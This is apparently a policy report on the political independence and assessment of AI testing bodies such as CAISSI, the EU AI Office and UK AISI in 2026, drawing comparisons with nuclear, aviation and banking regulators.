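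The table below applies three of Gilardi's questions to members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, before and after a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling. The last column covers CAISSI's director under a House bill that would write the centre into law.

| Question | FTC member, before | FTC member, after | CAISSI director under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
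| Term of office | 0.80 (seven years) | 0.80 | 0 (no fixed term) |
| Who appoints | 0.75 (president and Senate) | 0.75 | 0 (one minister) |
| Grounds for dismissal | 0.67 (neglect or misconduct) | 0 (none needed) | 0.33 (bill is silent) |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.11 |

FTC members still score 0.52 after the ruling, although a seven-year term does little to protect the independence of someone the president can dismiss at any time. The score doesn't reflect this because it is an average, so a long term can make up for missing protection against dismissal.

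Legal independence can also differ from independence in practice. A 1992 study by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared central banks in 72 countries. In industrial countries, banks with more legal independence had lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence made no clear difference, but inflation was higher where governors were replaced frequently. Martino Maggetti's 2007 study of European regulators found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. In 2013, however, Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop found that legal protection did help, as did a country's general respect for law. They measured actual independence largely by how often agency heads left early.

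CAISI lost two directors within about three months in 2026, and the White House forced out at least one of them. Early departures are an imperfect measure of political independence, since a director may leave for a better job.

### CAISSI's year

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of the centre, then still called CAISI, but he held the post for only four days. MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reports that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. There was some basis for concern about his past, because the centre tests Anthropic's models, but recusal could have dealt with much of it. Paul Christiano kept his job as the centre's head of AI safety even though he had once worked at OpenAI. Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

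Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in President Trump's first term, took over. Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to manage the centre with him, according to CNA's summary of a report in The Information. White House involvement therefore began months before it became public.

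On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. Later that month the Commerce Department took the details off its website without explanation.

In June CAISI lost control of its publications. A presidential order of 2 June assigned classified testing of models' hacking skills to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share results with developers and researchers. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was meant to last while the government put the order into effect, but it was still in place in November.

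Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He noted that the centre had published research on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek so that businesses could avoid unsafe ones. Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in August that the centre had also stopped publishing its tests of Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, which the administration had requested in its own AI Action Plan.

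The halt had at least one exception. In July the centre and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. A wish to protect American companies could explain this exception, since the finding embarrassed none of them, but it can't explain why the propaganda tests disappeared.

Fall left in July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed that he was stepping down, and most reports describe a resignation, though Khanna's letter refers to reports that the White House had ousted him too. Arvind Raman, who heads the centre's parent institute, became acting director and still held both jobs in November.

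Another presidential order, signed on 29 September, changed the centre's name. According to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), the order directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. CAISI became CAISSI, its third name in three years. The order changed no statute and gave the centre no new powers.

In October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials into its own offices, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, probably as part of the same arrangement. The informality is itself a problem because, if no document sets out who may instruct whom, an employee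 under pressure to soften a report can't tell whether they may refuse.

Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, adds that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and pushes aside privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding. But outsiders can't check unpublished findings, so the halt on publication makes the new reporting line more worrying.

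Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its experience in June supports this view. The centre was then several layers away from the White House, and its tests had little influence on the decisions about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. However, access helps safety only if staff can report bad news without losing their jobs, and the centre gained access without any such protection.

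### What a law would protect

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give the centre a basis in law. The House Science Committee approved an amended version in June. Under the draft, the commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection against dismissal, so it would not have kept Burns in the post.

The draft would help a little with publication. The director "may" publish evaluations when he or she thinks it appropriate, so an order to stop would override a choice Congress had given the director. But the secretary could replace a director who published too much. The draft also keeps secret any information a developer supplies, unless the developer agrees to release it. Tests of unreleased models depend on such information, so the developer might be able to block the findings the public most needs.

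The draft's most useful protection would require the White House to include the director in any interagency process it runs on AI policy, and would allow the director to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This would put in writing much of what supporters hope to gain from the informal reporting line. The whole section would expire after five years.

Other bills offer no more protection for the director. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) also leaves the appointment to the commerce secretary. A Senate bill from Todd Young and Maria Cantwell would establish the centre in law and keep it within its current parent institute, according to Briefly's *Tech bills of the week*. Saxena reports that by mid-September none of the AI bills that House committees had passed over the summer had reached the floor. Democrats won both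 chambers in November and have promised more oversight of AI policy, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They could at least demand testimony under oath about the reasons for the halt on publication.

Congress could also require the government to explain any dismissal of the director in advance. It already does this for inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies. The president must give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before removing one. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without notice. A judge later ruled that this was illegal but declined to reinstate them.

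### The president's power to dismiss

Regulators with much stronger legal protection than CAISI have lost their independence too. By law, the president could remove a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving any of these reasons. That September, two of the remaining commissioners told a Senate committee that they thought they could be dismissed next.

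In March 2025, President Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the law protecting FTC members from dismissal without cause was unconstitutional. It reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove anyone who exercises that power for him. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that Congress had relied on when it set up dozens of independent commissions.

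The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of most such commissions without cause. The Federal Reserve is an exception, because on the same day the Court upheld its governors' protection on historical grounds. The dissenting justices objected that the majority had left too much unclear, including the position of lower officials. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the ruling's language could apply to nearly all federal employees, although other precedents still protect them.

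If a new federal AI regulator could write binding rules, decide cases or sue developers, the president could therefore almost certainly dismiss its leaders at will. Congress might be able to protect the director of a testing centre from dismissal, though the government would surely contest it. The Court described executive power as carrying out a mandate from Congress against private parties, and left open whether offices without such power could have protection. CAISI may be such an office, because it tests models only with the developers' consent.

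The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also limit a president's influence over a commission by requiring a quorum or a supermajority for decisions. If an AI commission had five members and needed four to act, a president who dismissed two opponents would leave it unable to act until the Senate approved replacements. That would stop a president from using the commission against a disfavoured company. But it would also suit a president who wanted no regulation, and inaction is often the greater danger for a safety regulator.

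The ruling doesn't apply to state governments. New York, California and Illinois elect their attorneys general separately from their governors, so a governor who wants to protect a developer can't dismiss the official who decides whether to sue.

### Brussels and London

The AI Office is well protected from individual European governments, because the EU's treaties forbid members of the Commission from taking instructions from them. It is much less protected from the Commission itself, which makes the formal decisions on developers and also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of those developers are based.

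An earlier case shows how these jobs can conflict. In September 2025 the Commission was about to fine Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business. Reuters reported that the trade commissioner had held up the decision while the EU waited for the United States to cut tariffs on European cars. The Commission imposed the fine a few days later.

The threats have continued. In December 2025 the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, from entering the country because of his role in the EU's rules for online platforms. When the EU announced another fine for Google in July 2026, of €890 million, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price", Soares reports.

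Such threats might work because even a small tariff increase could amount to more than a large fine. The EU sells the United States about €530 billion of goods a year, so one extra percentage point of tariff on all of them would come to about €5 billion a year. The largest fine the AI Office could seek from a developer with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. The Commission has not yet fined any AI developer under the AI Act, so nobody can tell whether the threats have changed its behaviour.

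Moving the office out of the Commission would partly separate its cases from the trade talks. European data-protection authorities and the European Central Bank already have strong guarantees of independence. But since 1958 EU case law has restricted how much discretion the Commission can give a separate agency, and the governments that help set the agency's budget would still worry about American tariffs.

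UK AISI would score about as badly as CAISI on Gilardi's index. It is part of a government department, no statute protects it, and ministers can change its work. In February 2025 they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and said it wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech. But it publishes research, and Transformer finds that it has influence across government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to other regulators' rules. In July 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI.

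UK AISI's example supports the argument that closeness to leaders can strengthen a testing body. But the institute's position depends on ministers continuing to value it. A prime minister who disliked its findings could, without changing any law, do most of what the White House did to CAISI in 2026.

### The case against independence

Many people want regulators to answer to politicians for reasons unrelated to protecting companies. The Supreme Court quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". If an independent commission approved a model that caused a disaster, voters would have no official to vote out. How much danger to accept in return for faster medical research or a military advantage is a question of public values, which skill in testing models doesn't qualify anyone to settle. The Court also doubted that independent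 agencies escape politics, since they often become more obedient to Congress.

Independence can also slow a regulator down. In June 2026 senior officials from several departments issued an order within days of a warning about Fable. A commission that had to assemble its members and obtain secret evidence from the NSA might have taken weeks. The White House also gave coordination as its reason for moving CAISSI's officials closer.

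Both arguments apply more to decisions than to findings. A president can decide that a model's benefits justify its dangers without changing the testers' estimate of those dangers. Congress could therefore leave the decision to elected leaders and protect the tests from political interference. For example, it could give the centre's director a fixed term and require the centre to publish test results within 60 days unless the director records a security reason for waiting.

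Testing can't be fully separated from politics, because deciding which dangers to test for is partly a political choice. Ministers could make that choice openly, by publishing a list of risks, and leave the methods and results to the testers. Some results would help attackers, so for those the centre would have to publish its conclusion and withhold the details. These steps need not slow the response to an emergency, since officials could act on a finding the same day and publish it weeks later.

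## How regulators are assessed

Outsiders can use published test results to judge a model, but they learn less from them about the officials who ran the tests. The main result of good safety regulation is the absence of accidents, so assessors mostly examine how the agency works. They can ask it to assess itself, survey its staff, have officials from other countries review it, or audit its files.

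### Why a clean record proves little

Suppose the chance of a severe accident is 1 in 200 each year under a careful regulator and 1 in 20 under a careless one. The chance of n years without an accident is (1 − r)ⁿ, where r is the yearly risk. If the regulator is initially equally likely to be either kind, a clean record changes those odds as follows.

| Years without an accident | Chance of this record under a careful regulator | Chance under a careless one | Chance that the regulator is careful |
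|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 50% |
| 5 | 98% | 77% | 56% |
| 20 | 90% | 36% | 72% |
| 64 | 73% | 4% | 95% |

Five years without an accident, which is longer than the AI Office has existed, barely change the estimated probability that a regulator is careless. An accident is much stronger evidence, and one in the first year would raise that probability to 91%, but this evidence comes only after the harm. The table's figures also depend on the yearly risk staying constant for decades, while AI developers replace their models within months.

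Agencies often count their inspections, fines and licences, but these numbers measure activity rather than results. The lack of fines under the AI Act, for example, could mean that developers are complying or that officials are timid. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, so a count of findings would have made its supervisors look thorough.

Small incidents happen more often than disasters and can reveal a trend sooner, but officials see only the ones that somebody reports. If there were 40 incidents in one year and developers reported half, officials would count 20. If there were 30 the next year and developers reported 90%, officials would count 27. The count would rise by 35% even though incidents had fallen by a quarter.

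It is more useful to measure how an agency responds to a warning, such as how long it takes to decide and how often officials check that the company fixed the problem. While Silicon Valley Bank was still open, tracking decision times would have exposed the nine-month delay over lowering its rating.

### Self-assessment

In a self-assessment, a regulator compares its own work with a published standard. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency recommends starting with qualitative evidence, such as questionnaires, past decisions and comments from the companies the regulator oversees. Staff then compare this evidence with a reference, such as the agency's five principles, and write an action plan. The IAEA has its own questionnaires, based on its safety requirements. These require, for example, that inspectors can enter a site at any time and that the regulator can independently tell the public its opinions.

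Bel V, which inspects nuclear sites as part of Belgium's regulatory system, tried a method that *A Safety Culture Maturity Matrix for Nuclear Regulatory Bodies* (2018) describes. Seven employees from different departments met four times, for about three hours each. They rated 13 aspects of Bel V's culture, including how leaders supervise staff and manage workloads, on a scale with four levels:

1. Bureaucratic: people follow procedures and tend to work in isolation.
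2. Individual commitment: people take responsibility for safety but neglect teamwork.
3. Co-operative: departments work together, and staff raise differing opinions.
4. Holistic: the whole organisation concentrates on safety and adapts to new needs.

Each person first chose a level alone and gave reasons, then a moderator led a debate until the group agreed. The group concluded that Bel V's oversight might stop improving unless people from different disciplines worked together more. When Bel V polled its staff, 80% agreed with the findings, but only 43% rated their own involvement in the proposed changes as high.

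The meetings took about 84 hours of staff time, which even a small AI regulator could spare. But the method works only if people are willing to say unwelcome things in front of colleagues. The 13 aspects did not include regulatory capture or money, although the paper suggests adding them. Adding capture might not help much, because a group that had come to share the industry's outlook would be unlikely to notice that it had.

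### Staff surveys at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Anonymous surveys make it easier for staff to criticize their agency. The NRC's Office of the Inspector General (OIG) has hired outside firms to survey the agency's staff since 1998. The second survey, *OIG 2002 Survey of NRC's Safety Culture and Climate* (2002), compared its results with those of the first. Response rates have ranged from 53% in 2002 to 87% in 2009.

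The seventh survey took place in February 2020. The survey firm first held 13 interviews and four focus groups to find out what to ask. It then sent 80 questions to all 2,802 permanent employees, and 2,132 (76%) replied. The questions covered 13 subjects, including management, training, procedures for dissent and whether staff had to sacrifice quality to meet a deadline or suit a political agenda.

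The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020) shows that scores had fallen since 2015 on all 12 subjects that could be compared, and that nine of the falls were statistically significant. These were the largest falls in the survey's history. The score for recruiting, keeping and developing staff fell by 18 points, to 41% favourable. Agreement that management's decisions were consistent with the agency's mission fell by 13 points.

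Some of the largest declines since 2012 were in staff's confidence that managers properly resolved reported safety issues, and in their belief that the culture encouraged people to raise concerns. The totals alone could have hidden these declines, because at least 75% of answers about safety were still favourable. Senior managers were much more positive than ordinary staff. The inspectors stationed at nuclear plants, who see the most of the industry, rated management more than ten points below the agency's average.

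A raw score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Fewer than half of the answers about quality were favourable, but this was nine points above the average for American organisations. The survey firm also found that answers about management, dissent procedures and the agency's plans accounted for 73% of the variation in answers about safety. This doesn't show that better management would make the agency safer, because the same people answered all the questions at the same time, and someone who is unhappy at work may give everything a low score.

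The surveys have also been better at finding problems than at getting them fixed. In January 2010, Borchardt, the agency's top manager, told the commissioners in *Internal Safety Culture Update* (2010) how the 2009 survey compared with an internal task force's findings, and promised further analysis. Six years later, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *2015 NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2016) found that employees still worried about negative consequences if they used the formal dissent procedures. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) used the surveys to argue that the NRC had failed to build the culture it demanded from nuclear plants, an argument that was possible only because the inspector general had published the results.

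### The aviation survey after the 737 MAX

The FAA asked MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, to assess its safety division after the two 737 MAX crashes. Between October 2019 and February 2020, MITRE surveyed the staff, interviewed 17 executives and union leaders and held focus groups. FlightGlobal reports that employees thought their leaders had painted "too rosy" a picture after the crashes, and that nobody at the agency had taken responsibility.

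In a survey of FAA employees, nearly half of respondents disagreed that the agency based its safety decisions on data regardless of outside pressure, according to Lincoln Daily News' *FAA employees report industry pressure* (2020). One employee compared meeting with Boeing to turning up to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". *FAA Oversight Employees Pressured by Manufacturers* reports that the FAA's chief, Stephen Dickson, called it completely unacceptable that some employees doubted the agency took their safety concerns seriously, and promised a programme to encourage staff to report such concerns.

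Only about 25% of the division's 7,100 employees answered the survey. If 48% of respondents disagreed with the statement about data, the share of all staff who disagreed could be anywhere from 12% (if no one else did) to 87% (if everyone else did). With the NRC's response rate of 76%, the same result would put the share between 36% and 60%. The extremes are unlikely, but people with a grievance may have been more inclined to answer, especially while the FAA was under intense scrutiny.

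The interviews and focus groups make the result more credible, as does investigators' evidence that senior managers had overruled their own experts to support Boeing. But MITRE's survey can't show whether the culture was getting worse before the crashes, because there was no earlier survey to compare it with.

Congress then required the FAA to survey the division every year, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation*. The FAA's own researchers built the new survey, described in *The Development and Implementation of a Safety Culture Survey* (Worthington, Hu and colleagues, 2024). Annual surveys will let the agency track changes over time, but it is now assessing its own safety culture. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, provides some outside scrutiny by using the results in its own reviews. The National Academies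 still call the safety culture of regulators a relatively new concept, more than 30 years after INSAG-4.

### Interviews and observation

Interviews are better than questionnaires for finding out why something happened. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Mutual Impact of Nuclear Regulatory Bodies and License Holders* (2024) is based on nearly 50 interviews in 13 countries with experienced people from regulators and nuclear companies. The interviewees agreed that each side affects the other's safety culture, and that relations work best when they are respectful, open and focused on learning. The agency concluded that regulators should encourage companies to take responsibility for safety where possible, and give more detailed orders where a company or the regulator itself isn't mature enough for that.

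Agreement between the two sides is weaker evidence than it seems, because a captured regulator and a contented company would also say they respected and trusted each other. The interviewees described their own relationships, and the researchers had no independent measure of safety to compare with these accounts.

Assessors can also accompany inspectors at work. They may see whether an inspector opens a cabinet or just accepts the manager's word that its contents are in order. But inspectors are likely to be more careful when someone is watching, and an assessor usually has time for only one or two visits. At an AI regulator, an assessor could similarly sit in on a call with a developer and note which answers the officials question.

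### Peer review and the warning Japan ignored

The IAEA has offered full peer reviews of nuclear regulators since 2006. A government asks for one and chooses what it will cover. The regulator completes a self-assessment and sends documents, and a small team visits to decide which issues to examine. A larger team of senior foreign regulators then interviews staff, watches an inspection and compares its findings with the IAEA's standards. This team lists recommendations, suggestions and good practices. The IAEA calls the process "neither an inspection nor an audit", and the team can't compel anyone to follow its advice.

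In June 2007, almost four years before the Fukushima meltdowns, two IAEA officials and ten experts from nine countries spent six days reviewing Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) praised the country's "comprehensive" legal framework. The team also thought NISA investigated major events thoroughly and made companies act on what it learned.

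The table compares some of the team's findings with what happened later.

| Subject | The team's view in 2007 | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | NISA was "effectively independent" of the agency promoting nuclear energy, but the law could make this clearer | After the accident, the government moved regulation out of the ministry that promoted nuclear power |
| Division of work | The responsibilities of several bodies seemed "intertwined", and two of them needed clearer roles | The IAEA's accident report found it unclear which body could issue binding orders |
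| Staff | NISA needed a plan for its future workforce | In 2016, reviewers told NISA's successor to attract and train more skilled staff |
| Inspections | The team raised a problem with the inspection system | Japan did nothing about it before the accident |

The 2007 review team raised the issue of inspections, but Japan never took action, according to Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who helped the next team (*IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law*, 2016).

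The team therefore noticed at least two weaknesses that investigators later considered important. It misjudged a third, NISA's lack of independence, because it relied too much on the law. NISA was attached to the agency that promoted nuclear energy, and both belonged to the same ministry. The team noted that the law required the minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promotion, but a minister under pressure might not follow that rule.

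The wording also made the warnings easy to ignore. In three of the five main recommendations, the reviewers told NISA to "continue" something, such as its work on human error, so a busy minister could have read them as praise. Peer reviewers have a reason to be tactful, because foreign colleagues will review their own agencies too. The head of the French regulator led the team in Japan a year after France had hosted the first full review.

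Even a blunter report might not have prevented the accident. The team was reviewing the regulator's organisation and procedures, not checking whether a particular plant's sea wall was high enough. A regulator with better inspections and clearer authority would have been more likely to demand a higher wall, but it would still have needed to recognise the danger.

After the accident, Japan acted on similar advice. The IAEA reviewed the new regulator in 2016 and recommended improvements in most areas. When it returned in 2020, it found that Japan had strengthened its inspections. According to NEI Magazine, inspectors had gained the right to visit nuclear sites unannounced at any time. A fixed date for a return visit probably helps, because officials know they will be asked the same questions again. But in 2016 Japan also had a new regulator and a recent disaster, so the return visit can't explain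 all of the improvement.

### Audits

Auditors have stronger powers than peer reviewers and don't need an invitation. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Annual Plan Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets out how an audit works:

1. The auditors notify the responsible office and meet its managers to explain what they will examine.
2. They gather preliminary information and decide whether a full audit is worthwhile.
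3. If it is, they examine the programme in detail and discuss their early findings with the office.
4. Managers read a draft, correct errors and can add formal comments.
5. The auditors publish the final report, unless it contains sensitive information.
6. The office answers each recommendation, usually within 30 days, and the auditors check whether it does what it promised.

The last step makes an audit harder to ignore than a peer review. However, if the two sides can't agree, the inspector general can only ask the agency's chairman to step in. The office also judges its own performance partly by the percentage of its recommendations the agency accepts, which gives it a reason to make recommendations the agency will like.

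The NRC inspector general's choice of subjects matters as much as the method. The inspector general's plan for fiscal 2026 lists ten performance audits, including one on licence renewals and one on the agency's vehicles, but no new safety culture survey. This is a poor time to omit one, because the agency has a new mission, tighter deadlines and fewer staff than in 2020.

National audit offices assess regulators from outside. The US Government Accountability Office reported in September 2026 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had lost about 500 more staff than it hired in two years, mostly through voluntary retirements. Congress had given the NRC three new powers to attract and keep staff. By July 2026 the agency had used only one, paying 18 employees a total of $335,000 in bonuses. It had repeatedly delayed a planning tool that would show which skills it lacked, and it had no measure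 of whether the new powers were working.

An audit like this can find a shortage before it contributes to an accident. But auditors can assess whether a regulator is able to act more easily than whether it is willing to. They can count the experts who left, but the files may not show that an official chose not to pursue a difficult question. GAO had a similar problem when it reviewed the NRC's handling of Davis-Besse, because the NRC had not promptly recorded the reasons for its decision.

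### Grades for bank supervisors

The IMF and the World Bank grade bank supervisors against the Basel Core Principles, an international standard. The supervisor first assesses itself. Visiting experts then read laws and supervisory files, interview officials and bankers, and grade the supervisor on each principle using four grades, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". The grades cover both the supervisor's legal powers and how it uses them, but the powers are easier to verify in a short visit.

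If the grades measured supervision well, we would expect banks in countries with better grades to be safer. A 2011 study by Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache tested this on more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries. They measured how far each bank was from insolvency:

Z = (k + μ) / σ

A bank's score is its capital as a share of its assets plus its average return on assets, divided by the standard deviation of that return. A bank with 8% capital, an average return of 1% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points scores 6, so its return would have to fall six standard deviations below average to wipe out its capital. The study found no robust link between a country's grades and its banks' scores.

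The grades may mostly reflect written laws rather than how supervisors enforce them. Countries with risky banks may also adopt stricter supervision, which would hide its benefits. In an earlier study with Thierry Tressel, the same economists found that banks had better credit ratings in countries that complied with the principles on reporting information. Neither study tested whether grades predict bank failures.

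Broader reviews have missed serious trouble too. In 2006, the IMF called the outlook for Ireland's financial system positive, but two years later the Irish government had to guarantee its banks' debts.

Comparing two regulators' judgements of the same companies may give a better warning. Federal and state examiners inspected some American banks in turn, and failures among these banks were more common in states with more lenient examiners. AI bodies could make similar comparisons. If UK AISI and the AI Office tested the same model separately before comparing notes, a large difference in their findings would show that at least one had missed or exaggerated something.

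Surveying the people who do the checking can also reveal problems early. Boeing's survey of its delegates revealed undue pressure two years before the first 737 MAX crash, but Boeing had caused the pressure and also collected the answers. An AI regulator that relies on private auditors should survey them itself.

### The reviews that AI bodies face

DIGIT's yearly report will cover incidents, the safety of frontier models and possible changes to the law, according to the local radio station WRFA. The report is mainly about developers, so it won't reveal much about DIGIT unless legislators ask for more. They could ask how long DIGIT took to act on each incident and how many developers' accounts it verified. Members of the public can report suspected incidents to DIGIT, so the office could publish how many of those the developers had failed to report.

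Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate, by 2 August 2028, how the AI Office is working and whether it needs more powers or resources. By August 2029, and every four years after that, the Commission must report on the Act as a whole, including whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce it. The Commission must also assess the Act's enforcement by August 2031.

The first evaluation includes good questions about the office's ability to act, but the Commission will be assessing part of itself. It will have little reason to conclude that its political leaders discouraged a case for the sake of trade talks. The European Court of Auditors, which can examine the Commission's files, would be better placed to investigate that.

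In the United States, GAO and the Commerce Department's inspector general can audit the department's AI testing centre. Britain's National Audit Office can examine UK AISI, and parliamentary committees can question its leaders. AI bodies have no equivalent of the IAEA's peer reviews of nuclear regulators, because governments haven't agreed on a standard for what a good AI regulator does.

### A sample assessment of the AI Office

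The Nuclear Energy Agency's five principles can serve as a temporary standard. The table applies them to the AI Office using only public evidence up to the start of December 2026.

| Principle | Public evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership for safety | The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. The Commission has since proposed doubling its 38 staff. **No public evidence** on how managers treat staff who disagree with them. | Weak at first, now improving |
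| Individual responsibility | **No public evidence.** | Impossible to judge |
| Co-operation and open communication | The office has channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on models, and a panel of 60 outside experts. EU staff have a general right to question an order in writing. **No public evidence** on whether the office's staff use it. | Good with outsiders, unknown inside |
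| A systematic view of the whole | The Commission has named four main risks and sent its first safety questions within about three weeks of gaining its powers. In November it still lacked an overall picture of incidents. | Mixed |
| Continuous improvement | The law requires an evaluation by August 2028. **No public evidence** of a self-assessment or peer review of the office's safety culture. | Too early to judge |

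The long vacancy is the clearest weakness. It is harder to say why the office lacked an overall picture of incidents. Poor analysis may be one reason, but developers had also failed to report some incidents, and the office had held its full powers for only three months.

Under the EU's Staff Regulations, an official who thinks an order is irregular or likely to cause serious difficulties can say so in writing, and the superior must reply in writing. If the official still disagrees, the question goes to the next manager up. This resembles the NRC's procedures, but it covers orders and not technical findings, so an expert whose manager quietly softens a test report might not have an order to object to.

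Most of the public evidence concerns the office's structure, and what is missing is mostly evidence of how its staff behave. A staff survey would fill some of these gaps, but the safety unit is too small for precise results. If 76% of its 38 employees answered, there would be 29 replies, and a score would move by about ten points if three people changed their answers. The NRC's survey firm doesn't publish separate results for groups of fewer than ten, to protect anonymity. If the unit had four teams, at least one would be below that limit.

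Interviews by an outsider and a close reading of some finished cases would work better. The assessor could choose ten warnings that reached the office, including some that led to no action, and follow each from the first email to the final decision. Comparing successive drafts would show whether anyone weakened a finding as it moved up the hierarchy, and whether they gave a reason.
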